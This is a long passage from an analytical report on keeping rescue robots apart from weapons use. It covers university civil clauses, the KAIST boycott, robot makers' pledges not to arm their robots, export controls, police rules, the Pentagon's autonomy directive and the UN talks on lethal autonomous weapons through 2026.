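The Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof did not decide whether states may ban the clauses, although the Paderborn students' guide describes the ruling as permission to do so. According to the court's *Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026), this part of the case was inadmissible because the plaintiffs had not shown in enough detail that the ban violated a basic right. A university might argue that the ban violates its right to govern itself, but no university or faculty was among the plaintiffs. The judges remarked that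 the ban favours individual scientists, since universities cannot stop them from using their own results for military purposes. They also struck down a rule that would have forced universities to work with the armed forces whenever the state's science ministry thought national security required it, because only the federal government can legislate on defence.

Elsewhere, universities have changed the wording themselves. Paderborn's old clause committed research exclusively to "civilian and peaceful purposes". The new one, which the senate adopted on 8 July 2026, says that the university "contributes to a peaceful and democratic society". Tigges, in *Stellungnahme zur Abschaffung der Zivilklausel*, a motion to the student parliament, calls this abolition in all but name, which is fair because the new clause does not exclude any kind of research.

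Kassel was one of four universities in the state of Hesse with a civil clause, according to n-tv's *Diese Hochschulen in Hessen halten an Zivilklausel fest* (2026). Its senate voted for a weaker version on 4 November, according to dpa-AFX's *Uni Kassel ändert Zivilklausel* (2026), although 82 percent of the votes in a student referendum were for keeping the old one. The education union GEW Hessen counted about 400 demonstrators outside the meeting and passed on the complaint that professors hold an absolute majority in the senate despite being a minority in the university.

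Böhm reports that on 3 December the conservative CDU and the liberal FDP said they wanted to abolish Bremen's clause too. The state's science senator, Henrike Müller of the Greens, also wants to abolish it, although she had proposed writing it into law. TU Darmstadt still checks projects against its clause, and its ethics commission has set its meeting dates for 2027.

Opponents of the clauses say that nobody can tell civilian research from military research any more. Stefan Stache, a union representative in Kassel's senate, replied in Zivile Uni Kassel's *Zivilklausel Uni Kassel* (2026) that civilian goods have always had military uses, and that what counts is the purpose of the research. This test works for most projects but less well for the DRC, because DARPA wanted robots for disaster relief and also expected soldiers to use them.

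People also disagree about who should decide. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2024), a think tank close to the CDU, leaves the responsibility with individual scientists and wants universities to make them more aware of the dangers. In *Militarisierung von Wissenschaft und Forschung* (2026), Scientists for Future prefers ethics commissions with the civil clauses as their guideline. In *Für eine starke Zivilklausel an der Uni Kassel*, the campaign group Zivile Uni Kassel asked for an elected commission whose decisions would bind the university. A commission can remain after a civil clause is abolished, but it then needs another standard for rejecting research.

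### Japan's academy and the European Union

Japanese scientists have a similar tradition. In March 2017 the Science Council of Japan, the country's national academy, reaffirmed its 1950 and 1967 statements against research for military purposes. It criticised a defence ministry funding scheme for giving the government too much influence over the work. Since researchers can't control how others later use their results, the council advised them to examine their funding sources carefully. This is the opposite of Stache's approach, and it would have settled the question of the DRC, because a defence agency funded it. But the statement is not binding, and SCHAFT's founders had left the University of Tokyo several years earlier.

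The European Union applied a civilian-only rule to far more money. Its research programme for 2021 to 2027, Horizon Europe, has a budget of €95.5 billion, according to EUbusiness' *Horizon Europe* (2026), and the original rules required projects to focus exclusively on civil applications. The rule restricted a project's purpose but not how others might use its results. A European version of the DRC could have qualified, and armies could still have read everything it published.

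The EU has loosened the rule in steps. In April 2025 the European Commission proposed an exception for the part of the programme that backs start-ups. In June 2026 the EU extended its research and innovation funding to defence and opened a €100 million call for defence companies that want to grow, as EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call* (2026) reported. In October EU governments adopted AGILE, a separate €115 million programme for small defence firms. The Brussels Times' *EU launches €115m bid to fast-track defence innovation by smaller firms* (2026) reports that AGILE will also pay for adapting civilian technologies to defence use. That funding should lower one of the barriers Maaike Verbruggen described.

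The two sums together equal only about 0.2 percent of Horizon Europe's budget. The next research programme, FP10, may matter more. VIA Empresa's *L'horitzó del doble ús* (2026) describes a debate over opening FP10 to defence, now that security is central to the EU's agenda.

### The boycott of KAIST

On 20 February 2018 KAIST, the Korean university whose team had won the DRC, opened a research centre for defence and artificial intelligence with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. The Korea Times reported that the centre would join a global competition to develop autonomous weapons. *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (Walsh, Williams and colleagues, 2018) responded by announcing a boycott of every part of the university. The signatories said they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to its research projects until the president gave an assurance that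 the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". More than 50 researchers from 30 countries signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Noel Sharkey.

They also objected to Hanwha itself, which made cluster munitions and a sentry gun that they described as fully autonomous. Norway had excluded the company from its state pension fund on ethical grounds.

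The letter came out on 4 April, just before a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons. KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied almost at once that the university had no intention of developing "lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots" (Conn, 2018, *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*). He then pledged that KAIST would not do research "counter to human dignity including autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". The signatories called off the boycott on 9 April.

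The letter, which made no demands of Hanwha, took five days to work and required very little of its signatories. It probably worked because a university needs foreign colleagues much more than an arms company does.

Shin gave the signatories the narrow assurance they had asked for. Neither he nor they defined "meaningful" human control, and the assurance did not rule out defence work in general. The organiser, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, did not want it to, and told Times Higher Education (*Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off*, 2018) that AI had legitimate military uses, such as clearing minefields. Under the assurance, KAIST could still help to arm a robot whose weapon a soldier fires by remote control, like the one its spin-off company later worked on. It could also develop software that finds and tracks people, provided that a person decides whether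 to shoot. The same demand would not have applied to the DRC, because no robot there chose a target.

### A roadmap for roboticists

A boycott has to target a university, but much robot software comes from scattered groups that put it online for anyone to use. In *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, published in January 2026, Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, and Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm institute SIPRI address this problem. They note that preprint servers for biology and medicine screen papers for dangerous content and that robotics has nothing similar. Yet almost any motivated group can build a mobile weapon from open designs and shop-bought parts, while only a few governments can build a nuclear weapon. They recommend four practices.

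Universities would teach dual use within regular robotics courses, for example when discussing a robot's design, because students tend to see separate ethics classes as unrelated to engineering. Gill Pratt says he told the DRC's more sensitive teams about dual use, so these lessons would mainly have informed students on the other teams.

Funders, journals and professional bodies would encourage researchers to assess the risks of releasing their work. A funder could require an assessment before it pays, or a conference could give prizes for good assessments, which would need much less agreement than a requirement would. DARPA funded the DRC and would presumably have counted military use as a benefit.

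The community would limit the release of the riskiest material. Journals and conferences could screen papers, and people who wanted certain code would have to identify themselves and state its intended use, as gene synthesis companies already require of their customers. *An Introduction to Team ViGIR's Open Source Software and DRC Post Mortem* (Kohlbrecher, Romay and colleagues, 2015) describes software that the team released without any such check. A check might have kept the software from an armed group, but not from the US armed forces, which could easily have passed one and whose research agency could license the technology anyway.

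Roboticists would also agree on red lines, or uses they refuse to support. Some manufacturers have already pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots. A researcher could write such a limit into a software licence, then sue anyone who broke it or refuse them updates. Righetti and Boulanin concede that these limits would have a weak legal basis, though the limits would apply across national borders. If a DRC team had used such a licence, it would have conflicted with the sponsor's terms.

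### Scoring software for searching tunnels

Righetti and Boulanin offer a three-by-three grid as an example of how to assess a risk. The assessor scores the likelihood of misuse and the severity of the consequences from 1 to 3 each, then multiplies the two scores.

| Likelihood | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, low | 2, low | 3, medium |
| 2 | 2, low | 4, medium | 6, high |
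| 3 | 3, medium | 6, high | 9, high |

A low score may need no action, a medium score calls for measures to reduce the risk, and a high score calls for drastic measures, which can include not publishing. The grid's key is slightly inconsistent because it puts 3 in the low band but 6 in both the medium and high bands.

For the tunnel mapping and exploration software that teams wrote for DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, the likelihood of misuse depends on how finished the work is, how the researchers release it and how much skill someone would need to misuse it. Severity depends on who gets hurt, how widespread the harm is and whether the software causes it directly. The scores below are guesses, with two columns because people could reasonably disagree about severity.

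| Form of release | Likelihood | Score if severity is 2 | Score if severity is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paper that describes the method, without code | 1 | 2, low | 3, medium |
| Code for checked users who state their purpose | 2 | 4, medium | 6, high |
| Documented code for a common drone, free to all | 3 | 6, high | 9, high |

An assessor might choose 2 because the software only moves a robot, and someone still has to add a weapon. Another might choose 3 after imagining a drone with explosives in a crowded underground station. That difference alone moves the score for the controlled release from medium to high. Righetti and Boulanin also say that military use is not necessarily misuse, so people who trust their own army will score its scouting robots lower than people the robots might find. Righetti and Boulanin accept that the result is partly subjective, and recommend that a group with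 varied views do the scoring and publish its reasons.

The score doesn't include benefits, which the assessor has to weigh separately. The free, documented version scores worst, but it helps a fire brigade most, because the brigade has no engineers who could turn a paper into working software.

Scores also go out of date. In 2013, walking software for Atlas would have scored 1 for likelihood because only a handful of the robots existed and they were very expensive. Four-legged robots are now a cheap consumer product. Even if the researchers scored old code again, they could not take back copies that other people already had.

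### Objections to the limits

Open publication is a large part of why robotics has advanced so fast, and many roboticists fear that limits would do damage. Righetti and Boulanin largely agree, and call indiscriminate closure "very damaging". But they argue that researchers have options between releasing everything and releasing nothing. Researchers can leave out a few dangerous details, release a less capable version, or release the parts in stages and watch for misuse before releasing more.

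Some of these options have drawbacks that are easy to miss. Under the usual definition of open-source software, a licence may not forbid particular uses, so code whose licence bans use in weapons would not count as open source, and many companies would avoid it. Screening could also give companies or governments an excuse to keep research secret. Righetti and Boulanin raise this danger themselves and want the whole community to write clear rules.

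Ronald Arkin objects that refusal achieves nothing if others carry on, which is probably right for a single team. His objection is weaker against a rule at the main robotics conferences, because researchers in most countries want to publish there. Such a rule would not affect a defence laboratory that never publishes or a company that sells the robot. Arkin's objection also does not apply to researchers who refuse because they do not want to be complicit, since they are not claiming that refusal will change the outcome.

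Limits on release also come too late for much of the existing software, because armies already have the Robot Operating System, the flight-control program Betaflight and whatever the DRC teams put online. Limits can only apply to new work, and their value depends on how much a new release adds. A paper on planning footsteps adds little to the hundreds that exist. Righetti and Boulanin are more worried about general-purpose AI models for robots, which can run on many kinds of robot and need less engineering to adapt. If a rescue team trained and released such a model, an army could skip some of the adaptation that has slowed transfer until now.

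## Separating rescue from weapons when robots are sold and used

Research sponsors and universities have little say over a finished robot. The company that sells it has some control, because it can choose its customers and put conditions in the contract. Governments can block a robot's export, forbid certain uses of it at home and set limits for their own armed forces. They have also spent more than ten years trying to agree on limits for all armed forces.

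### Six organisations promise not to arm their robots

On 6 October 2022, six organisations published an open letter promising not to arm their general-purpose robots. Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics and Unitree make robots, while the sixth signatory, Open Robotics, maintained the Robot Operating System (ROS) and the Gazebo simulator. Its *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) describes about a year of discussion with the others before the letter.

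The signatories worried about robots that anyone can buy and that can get into places where people live and work. They wrote that arming such robots "raises new risks of harm and serious ethical issues" (Fortune, 2022). They also worried that armed robots would hurt their business by damaging public trust in unarmed ones. The Daily Dot took their complaint about "makeshift efforts" to arm commercial robots as a dig at Ghost Robotics, which did not sign. A year earlier, a gun maker had shown one of Ghost's four-legged robots with a rifle on its back at a US Army trade show.

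The signatories promised not to arm their robots or the software behind them, and not to help anyone else do so. They made weaker commitments to review customers' plans "when possible" and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk (SiliconANGLE, 2022). They also did not object to governments' existing weapons, saying they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that nations use (IoT World Today, *Boston Dynamics Pledges to Not Weaponize Robots*).

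Nobody outside the six checks whether they keep the promise, and there is no penalty for breaking it. Open Robotics could do little about software it had already released, because ROS has an open-source licence that lets anyone use it for anything. The US military had been building its own version, ROS-M, for years.

### Terms of sale

A contract is stronger than a letter because a company can act against a customer who breaks it. Boston Dynamics' *An ethical approach to mobile robots in our communities* explains that the company's terms forbid customers to use its products as weapons, to enable weapons, or to harm or intimidate any person or animal. A robot that finds a target for a gunner arguably enables a weapon, although the company might not read its terms that way.

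Boston Dynamics' terms do not exclude armies. The company confirms that armed forces use its robots, but only unarmed, for jobs such as inspecting hazardous places, rescue and logistics. It also accepts work on unexploded bombs and suspicious packages. An army can therefore buy Spot, the company's four-legged robot, for the same jobs as a fire brigade, and the contract limits how the army uses it afterwards.

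Boston Dynamics talks to customers before and after a sale, but it has learned of some unwelcome uses from the news. In 2021 the art collective MSCHF mounted a paintball gun on a Spot and let people control it over the internet. Boston Dynamics was furious, according to the Daily Dot. The artists wanted a large audience, so the breach was easy to discover. That spring, French officer cadets took a Spot on a combat exercise. A European distributor had supplied the robot, and Boston Dynamics told The Verge it had not known about the exercise in advance. The cadets had not armed the robot, so they may not have broken any terms, but the company was not in a position to know whether they had.

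A manufacturer that does find out can refuse repairs and software updates. That threat matters to someone who has paid tens of thousands of dollars for a robot and wants to keep it running for years, but much less to someone who bought a $1,600 robot dog from a reseller and can buy another.

### Armed robots since the pledge

Unitree, which sells the $1,600 model, is the hard case because a video showed one of its four-legged robots firing a gun three months before the letter came out. Air Force Times' *Robotics companies don't want robots weaponized* (2022) reports that Alexander Atamanov, a Russian hoverbike maker, had apparently fitted the gun to the robot.

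Customers continued to arm Unitree's robots after the company signed a pledge against arming them. In 2023 US Marines in California tested a rocket launcher on a small four-legged robot that the trade press identified as a Unitree Go1. In 2024 an Ohio company began selling a robot dog with a flamethrower for under $10,000, and reporters recognised the robot as a Unitree model.

Neither this nor the armed Unitree robot on Chinese state television proves that the company broke its word. It promised not to arm robots or support others in doing so, and there is no public evidence that it fitted any of these weapons or helped the people who did. Its promise to review customers applied only "when possible", and a company that sells thousands of robots can't interview every buyer. All six signatories could therefore keep every promise in the letter while their customers armed the robots.

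Boston Dynamics appears to have kept its pledge, and it sells fewer, more expensive machines. But an army that wants a four-legged robot with a gun can go to a company that never signed. LIG D&A, which now owns Ghost Robotics, and Boston Dynamics' sister company Hyundai Rotem both offer one. Ronald Arkin predicted that refusals in general would have this result. The pledge probably does more for police forces and fire brigades, which can tell nervous residents that the maker forbids putting guns on the robot.

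*Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* calls efforts like the letter "very narrow in scope", which is fair, since the letter is about mounting weapons on robots and leaves out surveillance and most other military work. Ludovic Righetti and Vincent Boulanin, who wrote the paper, also want someone, perhaps a committee of the main professional society for roboticists, to keep a systematic record of robots that people have misused. This would help manufacturers, who now depend on viral videos to learn of misuse.

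### What the export lists cover

Export law, unlike the letter, can be enforced through prosecution. The 42 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of civilian goods that could help armed forces, and each country decides which exports to license. The European Union and the United States use the same entry numbers for these goods. The main entry on robots is 2B007, but a few others are also relevant.

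| Entry | What it lists |
|---|---|
| 2B007.b | Robots specially designed to meet safety standards for "potentially explosive munitions environments" |
| 2B007.c | Robots specially designed or rated as "radiation-hardened" to withstand more than 5,000 grays "without operational degradation" |
| 1A006.a | Remotely operated vehicles specially designed or modified to dispose of improvised bombs |
| 9A012 | Drones that can fly out of the operator's sight for at least an hour, or for half an hour if they can also cope with strong gusts |

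2B007 is narrower than it looks, because the lists define a robot as programmable and exclude mechanisms that are "only manually/teleoperator controllable". Many bomb disposal robots have fallen under that exclusion, and they need a licence because 1A006 covers remotely operated vehicles. 1A006 sensibly exempts equipment travelling with its operator, so a bomb squad can take its robot abroad to help without asking for a licence under that entry.

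The radiation threshold is 5,000 grays, 25 times the rating of the small drone that flew inside reactor 3 at Fukushima. Even at 70 grays an hour, the highest rate TEPCO gave for reactor 2, a robot would take about three days to absorb that much. So the entry mostly covers machines that work for months beside spent fuel, as in the plants that separate plutonium, and leaves out many of the robots that explore a wrecked reactor. Together with the line on explosives, this makes the entry look more like a control on weapons factories than on battlefield robots.

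Ordinary legged robots usually fall outside export controls. Frey and colleagues report that four-legged robots can now carry up to 180 kilograms, far more than a machine gun weighs, but the robot entries on the control list have no threshold for payload, speed or the ability to climb stairs. The drone entries do have a performance limit, and LIG D&A's KCD-40, the cargo drone meant for disaster areas, would probably need a licence even without its optional rifle because it can fly for over an hour. A robot dog able to carry the same rifle upstairs probably would not need one, unless one of its parts, such as a good thermal camera, is itself on the list.

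### Software and unlisted robots

Software is even harder to control. The export control lists cover software specially designed to develop or produce a listed robot, so they don't cover a walking controller for an unlisted one. They also exempt basic scientific research and anything already in the public domain. Without these exemptions, a roboticist might need a licence to give a talk abroad.

The exemption also explains how Unitree could lawfully build on the published research behind Mini Cheetah. If export controls were meant to keep American research on legged robots away from China's army, they clearly failed in this case.

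Governments can also require export licences for goods that are not on their control lists. Under EU law, an exporter needs a licence for almost anything once the authorities warn it that the buyer intends a military use in a country under an arms embargo. The United States has similar rules for military buyers in several countries, including China and Russia. Because these rules depend on the end use, meaning what the buyer does with the product, even an ordinary robot dog can need a licence.

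But someone has to know what the buyer plans. Officials rely on exporters' paperwork, customs checks, intelligence and, after the fact, the serial numbers on captured equipment. They have a fair chance of stopping an order for 200 robots from an army's purchasing office, but are less likely to stop a single robot that a hobbyist buys and passes on. The lists also do little to control robots made in China, which does not belong to the arrangement.

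### Laws against armed robots

Neither an export licence nor a maker's pledge would have affected the Dallas police, who bought their robot in the United States years before they used it to kill a gunman. American lawmakers have been quicker to deal with armed drones than with armed ground robots. North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015 but did not ban less lethal ones. A 2018 federal law prohibits flying a drone with a dangerous weapon attached unless the aviation regulator has approved it, with fines of up to $25,000, but the law does not cover ground robots.

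A bill introduced in Massachusetts in 2023 would have filled that gap in one state by banning people from making, selling or using robots with weapons mounted on them, with exceptions for the armed forces, their contractors and bomb squads. In most cases, police would also have needed a warrant to send a robot into a home. Boston Dynamics and the ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group, supported the bill. The company had good reason to, since a ban would bind competitors who had not signed the letter and customers who ignored its terms. The bill did not pass in that session.

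San Francisco went further before reversing course. A 2021 California law requires police forces to write a policy for their military-style equipment, including remotely controlled ground vehicles, and to get elected officials to approve it. The San Francisco police had 17 robots, 12 of which worked and none of which were armed. While officials were drafting the policy, one member of the city's Board of Supervisors added a sentence forbidding the police to use robots as force against any person. The police deleted it, and their version let them kill with a robot when lives were in imminent danger and no other kind of force would do.

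The board approved this by 8 votes to 3 on 29 November 2022. The police said they had no plan to put guns on robots but might send one in with an explosive charge, as in Dallas. After a week of protests, the board reversed itself on 6 December, temporarily banning lethal use and sending the question back to a committee.

The police kept the robots. A bomb squad could go on using the same machine, and only the rule would prevent officers from attaching an explosive to its arm if a gunman were holding out in a building. A breach would be hard to hide, though, because someone would be dead. The California law was useful because it made the police write down what they wanted permission to do before any such emergency, whereas in Dallas nobody outside the police had a chance to object.

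### The Pentagon's directive

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander who sends out a weapon that chooses its own targets within a set area and time may have used appropriate judgment. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot, though people often think it does.

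Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapon systems twice, before formal development begins and again before the forces receive them. They check, among other things, that the weapon has been tested realistically and that it will stop or ask for help if it can't complete an engagement as the commander intended. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including those that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles under human supervision. The deputy secretary can also waive it when the military need is urgent.

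Whether a robot needs the review depends on who picks the target. SWORDS, the armed bomb disposal robot that went to Iraq, would not have needed it, because a soldier chose each target on a screen. The RACER vehicles that searched for targets at Fort Knox would not have needed it either, as long as an operator had to approve each engagement. The directive also does not apply to unarmed platforms, so a robot could go straight from a rescue contest to an infantry platoon without a review. It still would not need one if a soldier later mounted a remotely fired gun on it.

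The boundary could slip when a robot loses radio contact. Under the 2012 version, an uncrewed vehicle with a human-controlled weapon that lost its link must not select and engage targets that the operator had not already chosen. This rule is easy to write when robots wait for orders, but it will come under more strain as they spend hours out of contact. A commander who wants them to shoot during that time can ask for the senior review.

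Compliance is almost entirely internal, because the US Department of Defense develops the weapons, reviews them and investigates failures. But a law passed in December 2024 requires the department to report to Congress each year on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Too little information is public to tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon that the forces wanted.

### The United Nations draft

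Outside the United States, governments have their own policies, and since 2014 they have been discussing common rules in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) handles most of the discussions. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, it met for only ten days in 2026.

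The 18 December draft of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as at least one weapon combined with other technology, so that the whole can find, choose and attack a target without an operator taking part in those steps. A system still counts if a person set the target's parameters beforehand, or if it can be used without killing anyone. The description does not cover the Subterranean Challenge robots, which had no weapon. It also excludes an armed robot that is fired remotely, because a person chooses the target.

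States could not use such weapons if they could not foresee and limit the effects as the law of war requires. They should keep "context-appropriate human judgement and control", for example by limiting the types of target, the time, the area and the number of attacks. A weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement, including by learning during use. States should also review each weapon's legality before they adopt it.

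That review is the part most likely to matter for a converted robot. An army that gave a gun and target-selection software to a legged robot designed for searching ruins would be adopting a new autonomous weapon, and should review it as one regardless of the robot's history. But the army's own government would do the review, and the draft only encourages states to share their methods, subject to limits for security and trade secrets. States would also investigate their own incidents, and there would be no inspectors.

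The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks the text is good enough to start negotiating a treaty but leaves out two essential limits. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which responds to a later draft from July, proposes banning any autonomous weapon designed or used to target people. The ICRC thinks that in almost any realistic battle, such a weapon would risk unlawfully killing civilians, or fighters who were wounded or trying to surrender.

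The ICRC also wants to limit the weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. The December draft had told states to restrict targets to "military objects", and the ICRC objected that the July version had dropped the limit. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a day. Unlike a tank, the bus then returns to civilian use, and a weapon that hits it the next day may kill ordinary passengers.

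The ICRC also worries that weapons that target people could pass from armies to police, who may use lethal force only as a last resort, and that armed groups could acquire or modify them. The convention covers armed conflict, so even a strong treaty under it would probably leave cases like San Francisco to local politicians.

### The conference of November 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The convention's members met in Geneva in November for their Seventh Review Conference. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations.

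Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covered the weapons and raised objections about procedure. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but under the consensus rule they could not outvote the others. On 21 November the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. Whether it will be binding is to be decided at the end.

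Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the members had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying that technology was moving faster than diplomacy and that "Diplomats are very slow."

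Thöni has a point, because the mandate now refers to an instrument and every member allowed a draft to go forward. But the countries that blocked a treaty mandate in 2026 can also block a treaty in 2028. Countries that want a treaty could negotiate it outside the convention, where they wouldn't need consensus, as supporters of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions did. The rules would be stricter, but Russia and the United States probably wouldn't sign. Activists say that in a few cases armies have already used drones that strike by themselves. If that is right, states will be writing rules for weapons already in service.

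### Controlling the machine or controlling its use

A rule about the machine is easier to enforce, since a customs officer can inspect a robot and its data sheet. But a ban on selling tracked robots with strong arms would have kept guns off some robots while also preventing bomb squads from buying them.

A rule that restricts how robots are used lets rescuers keep theirs, but it is mostly enforced after something has gone wrong, and only against people under the authority of a court or a commander. The table applies the main rules to one four-legged robot as its job changes.

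| The same robot | Six-member pledge, if its maker signed | Export lists | Directive 3000.09 | UN draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches rubble | Allowed | Usually unlisted | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Scouts for infantry | Allowed, unless it "enables" weapons | Usually unlisted, though the buyer may trigger a licence | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Carries a rifle that a soldier fires | Forbidden | Military goods | No senior review | Does not apply |
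| Chooses its own human targets | Forbidden | Military goods | Senior review, unless waived | Allowed if lawful; the ICRC wants a ban |

The robot changes most in the third row, when someone adds the rifle. Only the pledge forbids that step, and no law prevents an army from taking it at home.

There is a case for putting more of the control on gun mounts, firing electronics and targeting software, because rescuers need none of these. Boulanin earlier advised diplomats to concentrate on the development stage, which supports this approach. Manufacturers could also add their own locks, and Righetti and Boulanin list geofencing, which stops a machine from working in certain places, and protection against tampering. Locks might frustrate a hobbyist, but an army with engineers would probably get around them. They would not have helped in Dallas, where the police needed only something to hold the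 explosive.

None of the main rules considers whether a robot was funded as a rescue project. The export lists come closest to taking origins into account, because several entries depend on what a product was "specially designed" for. A vehicle designed for soldiers counts as military goods, while a very similar one designed for firefighters may need no licence. This favours rescue robots, but the test is the designer's purpose, not the sponsor's.

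The American munitions list covers a few kinds of items, including experimental aircraft and some electronic equipment, simply because the Defense Department is funding their development, unless the contract identifies the work as being for both civil and military use. A rescue drone built with DARPA's money could therefore start out under stricter export rules than the same drone built with a fire brigade's. To avoid those rules, DARPA would only have to state in the contract that the work was dual-use, as Gill Pratt openly said of the Robotics Challenge.
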